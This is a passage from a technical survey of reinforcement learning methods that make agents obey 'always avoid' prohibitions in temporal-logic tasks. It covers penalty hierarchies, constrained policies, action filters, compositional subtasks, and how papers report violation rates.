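Options cause a similar problem. In the gridworlds, shaping helped the methods that learn over the whole product but made the option-based learner worse, and Toro Icarte and colleagues write that they aren't certain why. One possible reason, if the shaped reward replaces the ordinary reward inside each option, is that the terms no longer cancel in the same way. The option for fetching coffee ends when the machine reaches "has coffee", whose potential is −1 rather than 0. Fetching the coffee in n steps is then worth 0.9 + (r⁺ − 0.9)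 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, while breaking a decoration or wandering is worth 0.9. With r⁺ = 1, the 8-step clean route is better than a violation by 0.048, a tenth of the original margin. With r⁺ = 0.5, it would be worse than a violation. Toro Icarte and colleagues did find that shaping could slightly help the option-based learner for some combinations of r⁺ and initial values, which is consistent with this explanation.

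### Penalties in order of size

If a ban is enforced by a penalty, the designer can try to set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by violating the ban. Leahy and colleagues do this with a single number, the penalty multiplier η. For each pair of region types, they take the shortest of the routes that pass through the fewest regions the agent should avoid. η is the length of the longest of these routes, rounded up to a whole number. In a deterministic environment, η is the number of steps the agent may add to its route to avoid one undesirable step.

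The penalty for each worse kind of behaviour is then η times the penalty for the one before. The right-hand column uses their example of −0.1 for an ordinary step and an assumed η of 20.

| Event | Penalty | With η = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | R | −0.1 |
| Step in a labelled region that isn't the goal | ηR | −2 |
| Step in a region that the skill must avoid | η²R | −40 |
| Finishing at a goal that doesn't satisfy the task | η²R | −40 |
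| Finishing anywhere other than the chosen goal | η³R | −800 |

The proof that this works compares the smallest total penalty for a bad route with the largest for a clean one. A clean route has at most η steps, so its total penalty is at most ηR. A single bad step already carries a penalty of at least ηR, so no route with a bad step can beat a clean one. The same comparison works one level up, where a route that crosses permitted regions at every step has a total penalty of at most η × ηR, no more than the penalty for one step in a forbidden region.

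Under these conditions, an optimal policy takes a clean route if there is one and otherwise one of the minimum-violation or prioritized-safety paths described earlier. The conditions include a deterministic environment, undiscounted rewards and a large enough η. A learner doesn't know the length of every route in advance, so Leahy and colleagues suggest estimating η from experience, choosing it by rule of thumb or setting it very high.

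If η is too small, the ban becomes a weak penalty again. With η = 3, a forbidden step is penalized as much as nine ordinary ones, so the agent crosses a forbidden region whenever this saves more than eight steps. If η is too large, learning slows, partly because an agent that explores at random collects large negative rewards from the start.

The hierarchy also assigns the same penalty to a step in a forbidden region as to finishing at the wrong goal. If the only route to the right processing plant goes through one forbidden zone, the waste truck scores slightly higher by taking it, because it also gets the reward for arriving. If the route goes through two forbidden zones, the truck scores higher by finishing at the wrong plant. The guarantee doesn't cover these cases, so the size of the penalties determines which requirement the truck violates.

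On a slippery floor, η = 20 makes the truck accept a risk of about 1% to save four steps. That is much stricter than ending the run with r⁻ = 0, but even a large multiplier lets the truck trade some risk for fewer steps.

### Constraints on the policy

When a penalty and a goal reward are added together, a large enough gain in one can make up for a loss in the other. GenZ-LTL, from Guo and colleagues, separates the two. The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the label α⁺ and 0 otherwise, and a safety signal h that is 1 on a label in the avoid set A⁻ and −1 on every other step. It learns a value for each signal. The value of the reward is the usual discounted sum. The value of the safety signal, called the reachability value V_h, is the largest h that the agent will meet from the current step on, so it is 1 if the agent violates the ban at any of those steps and −1 if it never does.

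Guo and colleagues then define the feasible set as the states from which some policy has V_h ≤ 0. For states in this set, the objective is to maximise the expected reward subject to V_h ≤ 0. For states outside it, where every policy leads to a violation, the objective is only to minimise V_h.

In the two-route example, the short route has V_h = 1, so the constraint rules it out regardless of how many steps it would save. Guo and colleagues describe the feasible set as the states from which the agent can reach a goal safely, but the formula covers only safety. The difference matters when every route to the coffee breaks a decoration. An agent that stays where it is breaks nothing, so its state is feasible, the constraint applies, and it must leave the coffee unfetched. LOF with γ = 1 would fetch the coffee and incur the penalty. A state is infeasible if, for example, the robot is sliding towards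 a decoration too fast to stop.

The learner can't optimise this objective directly because it doesn't know the feasible set during training. Guo and colleagues therefore replace it with a problem that a standard algorithm can handle. Each update is limited to a small change in the policy and improves the expected reward minus λ times the expected violation. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts along with the policy. It rises where the agent still expects to violate the ban and falls towards 0 where the constraint holds by a margin.

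With a single multiplier λ for the whole problem, low risk in most places could offset high risk in a few. GenZ-LTL uses a neural network to set a separate λ for each state and subgoal, so λ can be high in a narrow passage between two hazards and almost zero on open floor. At states where a violation is inevitable, λ keeps growing until avoiding violations outweighs the reward, much as in the original objective.

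The agent also uses the values to choose among subgoals. When several labels would advance the automaton, it picks the one with the highest reward value minus λ times the safety value, so it can choose a distant coffee station in an open corridor over a nearby one behind a row of decorations.

A violation also ends the training episode. A GenZ-LTL episode contains many subgoals, since the program draws a new one as soon as the agent reaches the current one. After a violation, the agent therefore loses the rewards for all the subgoals it could still have reached, and this loss deters violations in addition to the constraint.

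Guo and colleagues don't prove that this training converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. In a random environment, the constraint is also looser than "never" suggests. The safety network learns V_h by minimising the mean squared error, so it predicts an average. If a route leads to a violation with probability p, the average of the largest h is 2p − 1, which is at most 0 whenever p is at most 50%. Read literally, the constraint would let the agent take a route with a 40% chance of breaking a decoration. Guo and colleagues measured far lower violation rates than this, perhaps partly because a violation loses the agent all later rewards.

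### A filter on the actions

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL) also learns separate values for the goal and the ban, but it uses the safety value as a filter. For each automaton state, the method collects the conditions that must hold to stay out of failure, as described earlier. It measures how well the agent meets them using signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL in which each proposition is a real-valued function of the state. For example, "off the decorations" could be the distance to the nearest decoration, which becomes negative once the agent is on one. The resulting measure, called the robustness, is positive when the agent is safe and negative when it isn't.

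The learner estimates two functions: Qʳ(s, a), the expected discounted reward after taking action a in state s, and Qᶜ(s, a), the expected value of the lowest robustness from then on. In each state, the agent considers only the actions whose Qᶜ is above a limit L, normally 0, and takes the one with the highest Qʳ. If no action qualifies, the formula doesn't define a choice, so the program needs a rule for that case, such as taking the action with the highest Qᶜ.

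The usual way to constrain a learner is to limit the expected sum of future costs. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* objects that a long sum is hard to predict, because the learner has to model everything that might happen later, and that the designer has to choose a limit that suits the size of the costs. With a cost of 1 for each step on a decoration and a limit of 10, for example, the constraint accepts a run that breaks nine decorations. The lowest safety value over the run only shows whether the agent was ever unsafe, so 0 is a natural limit for any task.

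An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, supports this choice. On tasks with a ban, the full method had an average success rate of 75.4%, while a version that limited the sum of costs reached 4.6%, even with the best of four limits (0, 10, 40 and 60). A run succeeds only if it reaches the goal and obeys the ban, so these rates don't show how many of the failed runs broke the ban. Both versions used hindsight relabelling, a technique that rewrites failed attempts as successes at whichever goal the agent reached. Without it, the success rate over a wider set of tasks fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, so the constraint works well only alongside a good method for learning to reach goals.

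To learn the lowest future value, the method uses a discount factor γ_c. The training target for Qᶜ is

γ_c × min(current robustness, next Qᶜ) + (1 − γ_c) × current robustness.

The second term weights the present more heavily, which makes learning stable but also makes distant violations look harmless. Suppose the robustness is 1 on safe steps and −1 on a decoration, and the agent will break a decoration k steps after its next action. The target is then 1 − 2γ_cᵏ. With γ_c = 0.9 this is positive for k = 7 or more, so the filter allows the action. With γ_c = 0.99 it is positive for k = 69 or more. This does no harm if the agent can still turn back when the filter starts blocking its actions, but a robot that has passed through a one-way door can't turn back.

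For this reason, the method raises γ_c towards 1 during training. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* proves that, with finitely many states and actions, the safety and reward estimates then converge with probability 1 to their optimal values. The proof requires the safety estimate to adjust fastest, the reward estimate more slowly and γ_c slowest, with the ratio between each rate and the next growing without limit. Step sizes of n^−0.6, n^−0.8 and 1/n at update n would satisfy this. The safety estimate must adjust faster than the reward estimate because it describes the current policy, which changes with the reward estimate. If the policy changed as fast as the safety estimate, the filter would always rely on safety estimates for an outdated policy.

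According to the paper, the final policy is optimal for the reward and, if possible, never violates the ban. This holds when each action has a certain outcome. In a random environment, the constraint applies to the expected lowest robustness. With values of 1 and −1, this expectation is above 0 whenever the probability of a violation is below 50%, as with GenZ-LTL. Raising the limit L to 0.9 would lower that threshold to 5%, but no limit below 1 lowers it to zero.

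The guarantee also covers fewer formulas than GenZ-LTL accepts, because *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* requires a formula that has a deterministic Büchi automaton. The coffee task and a patrol that repeats forever with a permanent ban both qualify. "Eventually stay in the yellow area forever", which appears in one of GenZ-LTL's test formulas, has no such automaton.

### When networks replace exact values

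The theorems of Leahy and colleagues and of *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* apply to exact values. Learned values can come close to these on small grids, but robots with continuous sensors need neural networks, and network errors affect each method differently.

A penalty hierarchy is difficult to learn because one network must represent values of very different sizes. With η = 20, they range from about 2 for a good finish to −800 for a bad one, while the choice between two routes without violations may depend on a difference of 0.1. An error of 1 is only about 0.1% of that range, but it is equivalent to ten steps of walking. A larger η makes the ban safer in theory but makes the values harder to represent accurately. Leahy and colleagues note that a smaller η than the proof requires is often enough in practice and speeds up learning, but the theorem then no longer applies.

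A filter only needs Qᶜ to have the correct sign near the edge of a forbidden region. But the action with the highest Qʳ often takes a shortcut near that edge, so the agent is drawn to the places where an error lets a bad action through. Rare errors also add up over a run. If the filter passes a violating action on one step in a thousand, about 10% of 100-step runs contain a violation.

The practical algorithm also differs from the proof in its learning rates. The proof assumes that the safety estimate learns faster than the reward estimate, but the pseudocode in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* updates both networks at the same rate. The paper suggests that its argument could be extended to infinitely many states, but this would not resolve the difference in learning rates.

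None of these signals prevents violations while the agent is learning. The agent learns the penalty for breaking a decoration, or which actions the filter should remove, from runs in which it breaks one, and it keeps taking random actions to explore. A "hard" constraint here is a condition that training aims to make the policy satisfy. A shield is a separate component that blocks unsafe actions both during and after training. Like Li and Belta's controller, it typically needs some model of the environment.

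## Subtasks that each obey but cannot be joined

A policy can learn never to touch a forbidden label and still leave the agent in a state from which the next subtask can't succeed without a violation. A more complete avoid set or a larger penalty doesn't fix this, because the problem is the state in which the first subtask ends.

### The nearer coffee machine

Suppose the coffee machine in the side room with the locking door is 3 steps away, and the room's only way out crosses a decoration. The other machine is 9 steps away in the open corridor, and the office is 6 steps beyond it. The option for fetching coffee earns 1 on arrival at either machine, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the near machine is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the far one 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. Neither route to a machine crosses a decoration, so a penalty of 1,000 for breaking one would not change these values. The agent goes to the near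 machine, and the option for reaching the office then starts in a room that the agent cannot leave without crossing a decoration.

From this handover state, as on any map without a clean route, the agent's behavior depends on the training signal. With a finite penalty for violations and a further penalty for every step, the agent crosses the decoration and breaks the ban. Under GenZ-LTL's constraint, it should stay in the room with the coffee and fail to deliver it.

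This map is invented, but the failure it shows requires only the short-sightedness that Toro Icarte and colleagues report in their own options. They note that their option-based learner can settle on a suboptimal policy even when it stores a separate value for every state. In their office example, going to the nearest coffee station only makes the route longer, but here it leaves no way to finish the task without breaking the "always avoid" requirement.

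The higher level can't correct the mistake because only one option leads from the reward machine's start state to "has coffee", and it covers both coffee machines. The higher level can learn that this option leads to a dead end, but it has no other option to launch. LOF avoids this problem because its designer has to name each coffee machine as a separate subgoal, so the planner can compare them.

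The agent can be trapped without a lock if a ban begins at the handover between subtasks. Suppose the agent must never enter the server room once it has coffee, and the coffee machine is in an alcove that opens only onto the server room. The agent walks through the server room to reach the machine, which is allowed because it doesn't have coffee yet. Once it picks up the coffee, its only way out is forbidden. The coffee option had the correct avoid set for its own stage and obeyed it.

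The handover state also includes speed. In the HalfCheetah shuttle task, Toro Icarte and colleagues' option-based learner managed only about 6 laps, against 9 for the learner that kept the task whole, and they attribute the gap to speed at the handover. The options run at full speed until the robot reaches a marker, so it overshoots by a few steps before it can turn, while the other learner slows down before the marker. This task has no prohibition, so overshooting only wastes time. If there were a decoration just past the marker, the robot would slide onto it during the next subtask, and no policy for that subtask could prevent it.

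Short-sighted options do well when the fastest way to finish one subtask is also a good way to start the next. In a second HalfCheetah task, the robot had to run past five markers in the same direction. The option-based learner did best, reaching the last marker in under 90 steps.

### Learning over the whole product

The learner that slowed down uses counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It keeps one policy for the whole product and, after each action, learns from a copy of the experience for every machine state.

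If the agent walks into the office without coffee, the real experience earns no reward, but the copy for "has coffee" earns 1, so the learner finds out how to deliver coffee before it has found any. The copies also spread knowledge of the ban. When the agent breaks a decoration on the way to the coffee, the learner also records that breaking it while carrying coffee leads to failure.

CRM differs from an option in what it records when the agent picks up the coffee. For the option, the subtask is over, so the learning target for that step is the bonus of 1. CRM's target is

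0 + γ × max over a of q(s′, "has coffee", a),

where s′ is the cell in which the agent is now standing and q is the learned value of each action a. The target therefore depends on what the agent can still achieve from that cell. In the locked room, it can't reach the office cleanly, so the correct value is 0. By the far machine, the agent delivers the coffee on step 15, which is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23, at the start. The learner goes to the far machine because 0.23 is more than 0, even though 0.43 was less than 0.81.

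Toro Icarte and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that CRM with tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each pair of state and action, converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The standard convergence proof for Q-learning applies because each copied experience follows the environment's transition probabilities.

The condition means the agent has to lock itself in many times. In the gridworld experiments, values start at 2 and fall by about 5% with each uneventful update. The far machine becomes the better choice only once the values in the locked room fall below 0.23 ÷ 0.9³, or about 0.31. If those values fall together, this takes about 37 updates for each action that keeps the agent in the room.

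The theorem also guarantees only the best policy for the given reward, and that reward may not penalize violations. The convergence guarantee does not apply with neural networks, so the 9 laps are an experimental result. CRM can also perform poorly when rewards are rare, which is the main reason for splitting tasks. In the task with five markers, CRM reached the last marker in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

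### Training each edge from the states the agent reaches

DiRL keeps a separate policy for each edge of its abstract graph, but it trains each policy from the handover states that the earlier policies produce. It works outwards from the initial vertex with a version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the cheapest path through a graph. Jothimurugan and colleagues repeat these steps until they reach a final vertex:

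1. Take the unprocessed vertex u with the cheapest known path from the start.
2. Run the policies along that path and record the states in which the agent arrives at u.
3. Train a policy for each edge leaving u, starting from the recorded states.
4. Estimate the probability P that each new policy reaches the next region safely, and set the cost of its edge to −log P.

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the shortest path is the one with the highest product of success probabilities. An edge with a success probability of 1 has weight 0, an edge with a probability of 0.98 has weight 0.02, and an edge with a probability of 0 has infinite weight.

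In the example with two coffee machines, suppose the specification has a single region for "at a coffee machine". DiRL trains the coffee policy, which goes to the near machine, and records handover states, all in the locked room. It then trains the office policy from those states and finds that it never succeeds. DiRL has detected the bad handover but can't repair it, because the graph has only one path and DiRL trains each edge at most once, so it doesn't return to the coffee policy.

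The repair works if the specification names the machines separately, as ((achieve c₁ or achieve c₂); achieve o) ensuring ¬d. Suppose the agent reaches the near machine c₁ with probability 0.99 and the far machine c₂ with probability 0.95. DiRL processes c₁ first and finds that the edge from c₁ to the office has a success probability of 0. It then processes c₂, from which the office policy succeeds with probability 0.95, and returns the path through c₂, with an overall success probability of about 0.90.

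The nine-room task with two ways to the top-right room has this structure. The bottom-right room is easier to reach than the top-left one, which lies behind the obstacle, but walls block the direct route from the bottom-right room to the goal. DiRL learned to satisfy this specification, but the baselines, including the option-based learner for reward machines, did not.

### Multiplying the edges

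Theorem 4.2 of Jothimurugan and colleagues states that the joined policy satisfies the abstract graph with probability at least exp(−c), where c is the total cost of the path. This bound is the product of the edges' success probabilities.

The proof covers runs that complete the edges one after another, switching policy as soon as the agent safely reaches the next region. The probability of such a run is the probability of completing the first edge, multiplied by the probability of completing the rest from the resulting handover states. Applying the same step to the remaining edges gives the product. This product is a lower bound because a run might also satisfy the graph in another way, for example along a different path.

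The proof requires only that each success probability apply to the states in which the agent actually starts that subtask; the subtasks need not be independent. If a designer instead tests the office policy from random cells in the building, the policy might succeed 98% of the time. Multiplying this by the coffee policy's 98% success rate gives 96%, but with the locked room the true probability of completing both subtasks is 0.

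Even when the estimates are correct, small failure rates add up:

| Success per edge | 5 edges | 10 edges | 50 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

These are lower bounds on success, and a failure can be a violation or a run that never reaches its goal. Suppose each edge succeeds 98% of the time, breaks a decoration 1% of the time and gets stuck 1% of the time, and the run stops at the first failure. Over 10 edges, the agent breaks a decoration in about 9% of runs. The overall success probability of 0.82 alone implies only that this happens in at most 18% of runs.

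Jothimurugan and colleagues list as a limitation that DiRL assumes training can restart from any state the agent has visited before, which is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot. They suggest running the earlier policies each time to return the agent to the right region. If each edge's policy succeeds 98% of the time, about one such run in six would fail before reaching the start of the tenth edge.

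DiRL also follows a single path through the graph, regardless of where in a region the agent arrives. Suppose the agent might collect coffee in either the east or west wing, and then needs mail from either wing. If decorations block the corridor between the wings, the agent should get its mail in the wing where it got its coffee. A DiRL policy must choose one mail room in advance, so some runs start on the wrong side of the decorations.

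DiRL's search can also miss the best path, because Dijkstra's algorithm assumes fixed edge weights and the weight of an edge in DiRL depends on how the agent arrived. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge this and call their processing order an effective heuristic. Suppose the agent can reach the mail room through the lobby with probability 99% or up the stairs with probability 95%. The next subtask then succeeds 50% of the time if the agent came through the lobby and 95% of the time if it came up the stairs. DiRL keeps the lobby path because it is more likely to reach the mail room, and trains the next edge only from where that path arrives. The agent then completes both subtasks about 50% of the time, although about 90% was possible.

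R-AVI, an earlier hierarchical method used as a baseline in DiRL's experiments, retrains every edge several times with different starting states. Jothimurugan and colleagues say this repetition is why R-AVI fails to scale to complex specifications.

### How far ahead a policy should look

GenZ-LTL and similar methods train one policy for many formulas. Each new formula has a new automaton, so these methods can't learn a value for every state of the product in advance. Instead, the designer has to decide how much of the remaining task to give the policy as input.

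DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate published in 2025, gives the policy a sequence of future subgoals. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, develop this idea further. They find a path through the automaton to acceptance and describe each step with two formulas. β⁺ is true for labels that move the automaton to the next state on the path, and β⁻ is true for labels that move it to any state other than the current one or the next. For the coffee task, the first two steps are

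(c ∧ ¬d, d), (o ∧ ¬d, d).

The policy receives the whole sequence of subgoals. An attention mechanism, a part of the neural network that learns how much weight to give each subgoal, lets later subgoals affect how the policy approaches the current one. Jackermeier and colleagues justify this with a case much like the locked room. An agent must achieve a and then b, but one way to achieve a is to enter a room that locks behind it, which makes b impossible.

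This approach keeps the ban in every step of the sequence, but it can forbid progress that the task allows. If the task requires coffee and mail in either order, a sequence that starts with coffee puts the mail in β⁻, because picking up the mail moves the automaton to a state that isn't on the chosen path. GenZ-LTL's avoid set leaves out such labels.

Telling the agent that the office comes next also isn't enough to avoid the locked room. The agent must be able to observe that the door locks, and it must train on maps where the choice of coffee machine matters. If every machine in its training maps has a clean exit, training gives it no incentive to give up the shorter route.

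Guo and colleagues argue that solving one subgoal at a time is more effective. They object that a policy trained on sequences of subgoals may meet unfamiliar ones. DeepLTL, for example, trains on random sequences up to a certain length, and a new formula may need a longer one. GenZ-LTL receives only the current subgoal, so the length of the task doesn't change its input.

Their comparison in the environment with coloured regions gives evidence both for and against looking ahead. On four formulas that probably required sequences from DeepLTL's training, DeepLTL's successful runs took 220 steps on average and GenZ-LTL's took 255, which suggests that looking ahead helps find shorter routes. But GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99% of runs, compared with 91% for DeepLTL. On four formulas with longer sequences, GenZ-LTL was also faster, at 409 steps compared with 505, and succeeded in 98% of runs compared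 with 87%.

These results provide little evidence about dead ends. The other test environment is an open grid whose edges wrap around, and the one with coloured regions has walls only at its boundary. Neither has doors that lock, and all the formulas in this comparison can be satisfied. A short-sighted agent may take a longer route there, but it can usually still finish. Testing foresight would require maps where some ways of reaching one subgoal make the next impossible to reach.

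Guo and colleagues acknowledge that GenZ-LTL can miss a solution because it solves subgoals greedily, so a task may still be possible when the method runs out of subgoals and reports failure. If the agent can restart in the same environment, they suggest trying the possible sequences of subgoals one by one.

In the coffee example, restarting doesn't help because both machines have the label {c}, so the only sequence is coffee and then office, and the policy goes to the near machine each time. With separate labels for the machines, the agent could try the near one, fail, restart and try the far one. But a task with five stages and two choices at each has 2⁵ = 32 sequences to try. Switching subgoals after a time limit doesn't help either, because the agent in the locked room already has the coffee, and every label that would advance the automaton requires reaching the office.

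GenZ-LTL's training may still teach some general caution. Each episode contains many subgoals, so the agent practises each one from places where earlier ones ended. If the learned values include the rewards for later subgoals, the agent also has a reason to avoid places from which most subgoals are hard to reach. But it doesn't know which subgoal will come next, so it can only learn which places are good on average.

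### Contracts between subtasks

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) addresses the handover between subtasks by giving each one a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. From *every* entry state, the subtask's policy must reach an exit state within the time limit with at least a given probability p.

Subtasks may be combined only if they are composable, meaning that for any two subtasks, either all exit states of one are entry states of the other or none are. The same subtasks are then available from every state where a given subtask can end.

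Neary and colleagues then build a small planning model in which each action is a whole subtask that succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to a failure state. By their Theorem 1, if every subtask meets its specification from each of its entry states, the joined system succeeds with at least the probability that the planning model predicts.

These rules require separate subtasks for the near and far coffee machines. The office subtask has no useful guaranteed probability of success from the locked room, so the room can't be among its entry states. If a single coffee subtask could end at either machine, some of its exit states would be in the office subtask's entry set and others would not, which the composability rule forbids. With two coffee subtasks, the planner can detect that the office subtask can't follow the one for the near machine.

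The contract is stronger than DiRL's estimate because it covers every entry state, whereas DiRL averages over the handover states of one path. If a retrained coffee policy stops on the other side of the machine, DiRL's figure for the office edge may no longer be correct. Under a contract, the office policy needs no new test as long as the coffee policy still ends in the agreed set.

In the experiments, the agent had to cross a labyrinth with a success probability of at least 0.95, and touching lava failed the task. In the gridworld version, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a different one. An optimizer calculated the success rate each subtask needed, and training began on the shortest route, which passed through the lava rooms. One subtask on this route needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 when its training budget ran out. The optimizer then chose a longer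 route without lava, made up of five subtasks that each needed a success rate of 0.99, for a combined probability of about 0.951. The agent met the requirement in under two million training steps.

Training a single policy for the whole labyrinth took about 30 million steps. Neary and colleagues note that this comparison isn't fair, because their method is given the entry and exit states in advance.

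In the second version of the labyrinth, the agent rolls a ball and its state includes velocity, so a contract can limit speed. A subtask reaches an exit state and finishes only when the ball is within 0.5 metres of a chosen point and moving at no more than 0.5 metres per second. A similar limit at each marker would force the HalfCheetah options to slow down, although a limit stricter than necessary would reduce the number of laps.

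One condition for preserving the "always avoid" requirement is that a violation must prevent the subtask from counting as complete. Lava meets this condition because touching it fails the task. But the contract requires only that the agent reach an exit state, so an agent that can break a decoration and walk on can still meet it. The designer can prevent this by defining the exit states over the product, so that an exit requires both the right cell and an automaton that hasn't failed.

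The other condition is that the probability must hold from the worst entry state. Neary and colleagues instead estimate each subtask's average success rate over 300 runs from random entry states. If a subtask always fails from one entry state in a hundred, its average can still be 0.98 while its worst case is 0. They describe their estimates as rough, especially for the rolling ball, which has infinitely many entry states.

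They suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, to get a high-confidence range for the true average. With 300 runs, the true average is at most about 7 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence. An observed rate of 0.97 therefore supports claiming a true rate of at least about 0.90, and multiplying 0.90 over five subtasks gives 0.59.

Training a subtask from many entry states makes it more robust to how the previous subtask ended. Neary and colleagues sample starting states uniformly from the entry set. A stricter approach would concentrate training on the entry states where the policy does worst. But no amount of training helps from the locked room, where every policy fails, so a state like that has to be removed from the previous subtask's exit set.

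### Proving that an edge is safe

Where the environment's transition probabilities are known, a designer can prove a subtask's success rate instead of estimating it. One way is to find a function V that assigns each state a number of at least 0, as a measure of danger. To prove a success rate of 0.98, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most 1 in every state where the subtask may start.
- V is at least 50, which is 1 ÷ 0.02, in every forbidden state.
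- In every other state outside the goal where V is below 50, the policy's next action reduces V on average by at least some fixed amount.

A certificate is a function that starts at 1 or less, never becomes negative and falls on average. It has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching 50. It also can't keep falling forever, so in the remaining cases the agent must reach the goal. The agent therefore reaches the goal without a violation with probability at least 0.98.

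Two certified subtasks can be joined only if every goal state of the first is a state where the second subtask's V is at most 1. The designer can then multiply their probabilities without sampling. No certificate for the office subtask can include the locked room among its starting states, because it would prove that the agent can leave the room without violating the "always avoid" requirement, which is impossible. To join the two subtasks, the designer would have to remove the near machine from the coffee subtask's goal states and certify the coffee policy again.

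The proof depends on an accurate model, which reinforcement learning usually doesn't have. The designer also has to check the conditions over the whole state space, including states never visited in training.

### Linking the values of successive subtasks

The handover problem can also be solved by changing what the first subtask is worth. Let W₂(s) be the highest probability of reaching the office from state s without touching a decoration. The coffee subtask normally earns 1 at any coffee machine. If it instead earns W₂(s) on arriving in state s, and 0 for breaking a decoration, its best value is

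W₁(s) = the maximum over policies of E[W₂(handover state), counted as 0 after a violation].

W₁ is then the highest probability of completing the whole task without a violation. In the example, the near machine has value 0 and the far one has value 1, so the coffee policy goes to the far one. The two subtasks still have separate policies, but the value of the second determines the reward for the first.

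The original learning method for reward machines, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), links its values in a similar way. It learns a separate value function for each machine state, and when the machine changes state, the update for the old state's function uses the value from the new state's function. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that, with tables, QRM behaves identically to CRM. A learner therefore becomes short-sighted because it treats the end of each subtask as the end of the problem, not because of splitting the value function by automaton state alone.

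In a deterministic environment where only feasibility matters, the link can be simpler. The designer finds the states from which the agent can still reach the office while avoiding d, then changes the coffee subtask from "reach c, avoid d" to "reach c in one of these states, avoid d". For longer tasks, the designer starts with the last subtask and works backwards.

Both versions need accurate values for the later subtasks. If W₂ is too high in the locked room because the agent has rarely been there, the coffee policy still goes to the near machine. An endless patrol between two goals has no last subtask to start from, so the learner has to improve both values together, updating each from the current estimate of the other.

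Linked values also make skills harder to reuse, because the best way to fetch coffee depends on what comes afterwards. For tasks that visit three of five possible goals in order under a fixed ban, five separate reach-avoid policies are enough if each ignores what follows. With linked values, covering all such tasks can take up to 60 policies for the first stage, 20 for the second and 5 for the third.

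## What the experiments measure

How often a trained agent is counted as breaking a prohibition depends on how a paper classifies its runs. A run with a time limit ends when the agent satisfies the formula, breaks it beyond repair, or reaches the limit having done neither. Guo and colleagues report the shares of runs with these outcomes as the success rate, the violation rate and the "other" rate.

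A success rate alone does not show whether a failed run broke a rule or ran out of time. A robot succeeds 67% of the time whether it breaks a decoration or gets lost on every third errand. A violation rate alone is also misleading, because a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero.

### Tasks that end

Guo and colleagues tested GenZ-LTL in two environments, LetterWorld (the 7 × 7 grid of letters) and ZoneEnv (the robot among coloured regions). They compared it with DeepLTL, LTL2Action, GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings, running these baselines themselves from the official code. LTL2Action gives the policy the whole formula through a neural network that processes its syntax tree. GCRL-LTL uses a heuristic to pick a sequence of subgoals, and RAD-embeddings gives the policy a learned summary of the automaton. Guo and colleagues trained every method for 15 million steps with five random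 seeds and tested each policy 100 times per formula.

These are the averages over the four longest ZoneEnv formulas:

| Method | Success | Violation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| LTL2Action | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.71 |

GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings have the same success rate, but their violation rates differ by nine points. Comparing only success rates would miss this difference.

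The formulas themselves, which Guo and colleagues list in an appendix, weaken the violation column considerably. One of the four is

F(blue ∧ (¬yellow U (green ∧ F(yellow ∧ (¬(magenta ∨ green) U blue))))).

One of the four long ZoneEnv formulas cannot be violated by any finite run, even though it contains "not yellow until green". If the robot enters yellow on its way from blue to green, it can go back to blue and try that leg again, because the outer F requires only one good attempt. Two of the other three long ZoneEnv formulas also cannot be violated by a finite run, and the same is true of seven of the sixteen finite formulas in the whole comparison. Some of the negations have no effect. For example, F(¬green U yellow), which appears inside one formula, means the same as F yellow, because the "until" is already satisfied when the robot reaches yellow.

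A run can violate only one of the long ZoneEnv formulas. That formula starts with ¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ …), so entering magenta or yellow before blue violates it permanently. The violation rate on this formula was 0.01 for GenZ-LTL, 0.02 for RAD-embeddings, 0.12 for DeepLTL and 0.49 for LTL2Action. DeepLTL's average of 0.03 is this 0.12 divided by four, the number of formulas averaged.

GCRL-LTL has violation rates of 0.08 to 0.11 on the three formulas that no run can violate. Those rates presumably measure something else, perhaps how often a run enters a region it should avoid under the subgoal sequence GCRL-LTL chose. This makes its 0.09 in the table hard to compare with the other methods' figures.

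The four shorter ZoneEnv formulas are a better test because a run can violate each of them. On these formulas, the average violation rate was 0.01 for GenZ-LTL, 0.04 for both DeepLTL and RAD-embeddings, and 0.17 for LTL2Action. In LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL's rate was 0.00 on every formula, while RAD-embeddings reached 0.17 and 0.13 on the two hardest formulas that a run can violate. DeepLTL's rate was at most 0.03 on every LetterWorld formula, so the prohibitions mostly held without an explicit constraint.

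A reported violation rate of 0.00 could mean up to two violations in 500 runs after rounding. Even with no violations, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes the runs are independent, but they come from only five trained policies.

Violation rates also rise when the robot is harder to control. When Guo and colleagues replaced the simple robot with a four-legged one, GenZ-LTL's violation rate on the formula that starts with "not magenta or yellow until blue" rose from 0.01 to 0.08. DeepLTL's rose from 0.12 to 0.39, and none of its runs with the four-legged robot succeeded. On the three long formulas that no run can violate, the four-legged DeepLTL agent had violation and success rates of 0.00, so its violation rate alone would make it look perfectly safe.

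### Tasks that never end

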